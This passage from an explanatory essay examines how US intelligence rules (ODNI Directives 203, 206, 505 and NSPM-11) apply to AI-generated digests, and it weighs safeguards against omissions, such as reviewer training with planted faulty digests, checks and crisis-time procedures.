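Reviewers also need to have seen digests fail. In the nuclear experiment, a single obvious failure brought people's reliance on the AI back down. An agency can expose reviewers to failures in training by mixing faulty digests with good ones and showing the source texts afterwards. Most of the planted faults should be omissions, because reviewers rarely discover those in their daily work.

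### The rules for US intelligence agencies

US agencies have rules for human analysts that match some of these checks. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, separate intelligence from their assumptions and judgments, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. It also defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%, so a digest that changes one to the other makes a measurable error. The scale does not include "possible" or "may".

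Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes that point to the most original usable source. An analyst who cites an AI digest when the original report is available would break this rule. The directive also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which sources conflict.

But Directive 206 does little to reveal omissions. Endnotes list only the sources that support the text. Analysts may add other references for background, but not merely to show how widely they searched. A reader who sees four alarming reports may therefore not learn whether the analyst had only those four or 40 in total. The directive also covers only the types of product that an agency sends to outside readers. An AI digest that an analyst uses at their own desk is not covered, even if the president's brief later depends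 on it.

There is also an exception for crises. An agency with no time to add the sourcing can send the product without it and reissue the full version within 30 days. By then, leaders may have already acted on the first version. In August 1964, American planes bombed North Vietnam the day after the supposed attack.

A standard signed in December 2024 sets out how intelligence officers should cite generative AI and AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. In January 2025, Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operations prevent it. AI systems must also let staff follow Directives 203 and 206, and agencies must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Traceability would make it easier to check whether the sources support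 a summary's claims. A label shows readers that a model was involved, but it doesn't help them find what the model left out.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's 5 June memorandum on faster adoption of AI, rescinded the 2024 memorandum on which Directive 505 had based its risk rules, along with "associated guidance". It doesn't mention Directive 505, so it is unclear whether the labelling rule is still in force. It called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. Standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum that covers its limitations were due within 120 days, by 3 October.

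The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". For a summary, somebody still has to decide what "as required" means. If the new methods test only whether each sentence has support in the original message, a model could pass and still omit every offer of talks. Agencies may also classify the methods, and then outsiders won't be able to check them.

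An Air Force intelligence unit has raised this problem as a research question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks, but does not answer, how anyone can verify that a model's intelligence summaries meet Directive 203. The unit considers the ability to summarize everything the agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore", but notes that the same input can give different outputs and that a model may invent its sources.

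A June 2026 article in the CIA's journal argues that generative AI influences an analyst's reasoning before there is a conclusion to check, because it affects how the analyst frames the problem and which explanations they consider. By this argument, an analyst who starts the day with a digest has already accepted its choice of subjects. The article also warns that junior analysts may learn less if they work with a model instead of a mentor. It is an essay and reports no experiment, but its main claim fits the evidence that facts selected by a model can change readers' decisions.

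The article recommends that analysts mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used, and that agencies audit AI's part in mistaken threat assessments. These records would help an investigator work out later why a digest left out the envoy. The article also recommends combining several models with human judgment so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusion. Given the evidence that models share errors, most of the independent judgment would have to come from people.

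### Do safeguards cost too much time?

A digest saves no time if checking it takes longer than reading the original messages. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies, source validation or approval. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article, warns that rules for analysis can become a bureaucratic performance. It cites Sherman Kent, who shaped modern US intelligence analysis, for the view that late analysis is useless. Directive 203 requires analysis to arrive in time for readers to act on it.

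Comparing every digest with its source by hand takes at least as long as reading all the reports, so the objection is strong against this method. But reviewers would spend that time, not the leader, and four reviewers could finish 20 comparisons in about 42 minutes.

It is much weaker against the other safeguards. An agency can run swap tests, write its checklist and train its staff before a crisis. Links, quotations and counts take seconds to produce. Automatic checks do raise false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 13% of good digests would send back two or three of every 20 good digests for a needless eight-minute reading, a modest delay in most crises.

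An agency could also send a digest at once, quoting the operative sentences and noting that nobody has checked the rest. The full check could follow within an hour, and until then the leader could put off any step that is hard to reverse. This resembles the exception in Directive 206, but with a deadline that suits a crisis.

The leader often doesn't need a digest of the most important messages, because ultimatums, formal diplomatic notes and written offers are usually short enough to read in full. Abeken's telegram from Ems had about 240 words, which take a minute to read. A 3,000-word letter from another head of government takes 12 minutes. The transcript of a two-hour speech might take an hour, but an adviser can read all of it and mark the passages that the leader should see. If a letter arrives with 300 pages of cables, the leader can read the letter in full and use a digest only for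 the cables.
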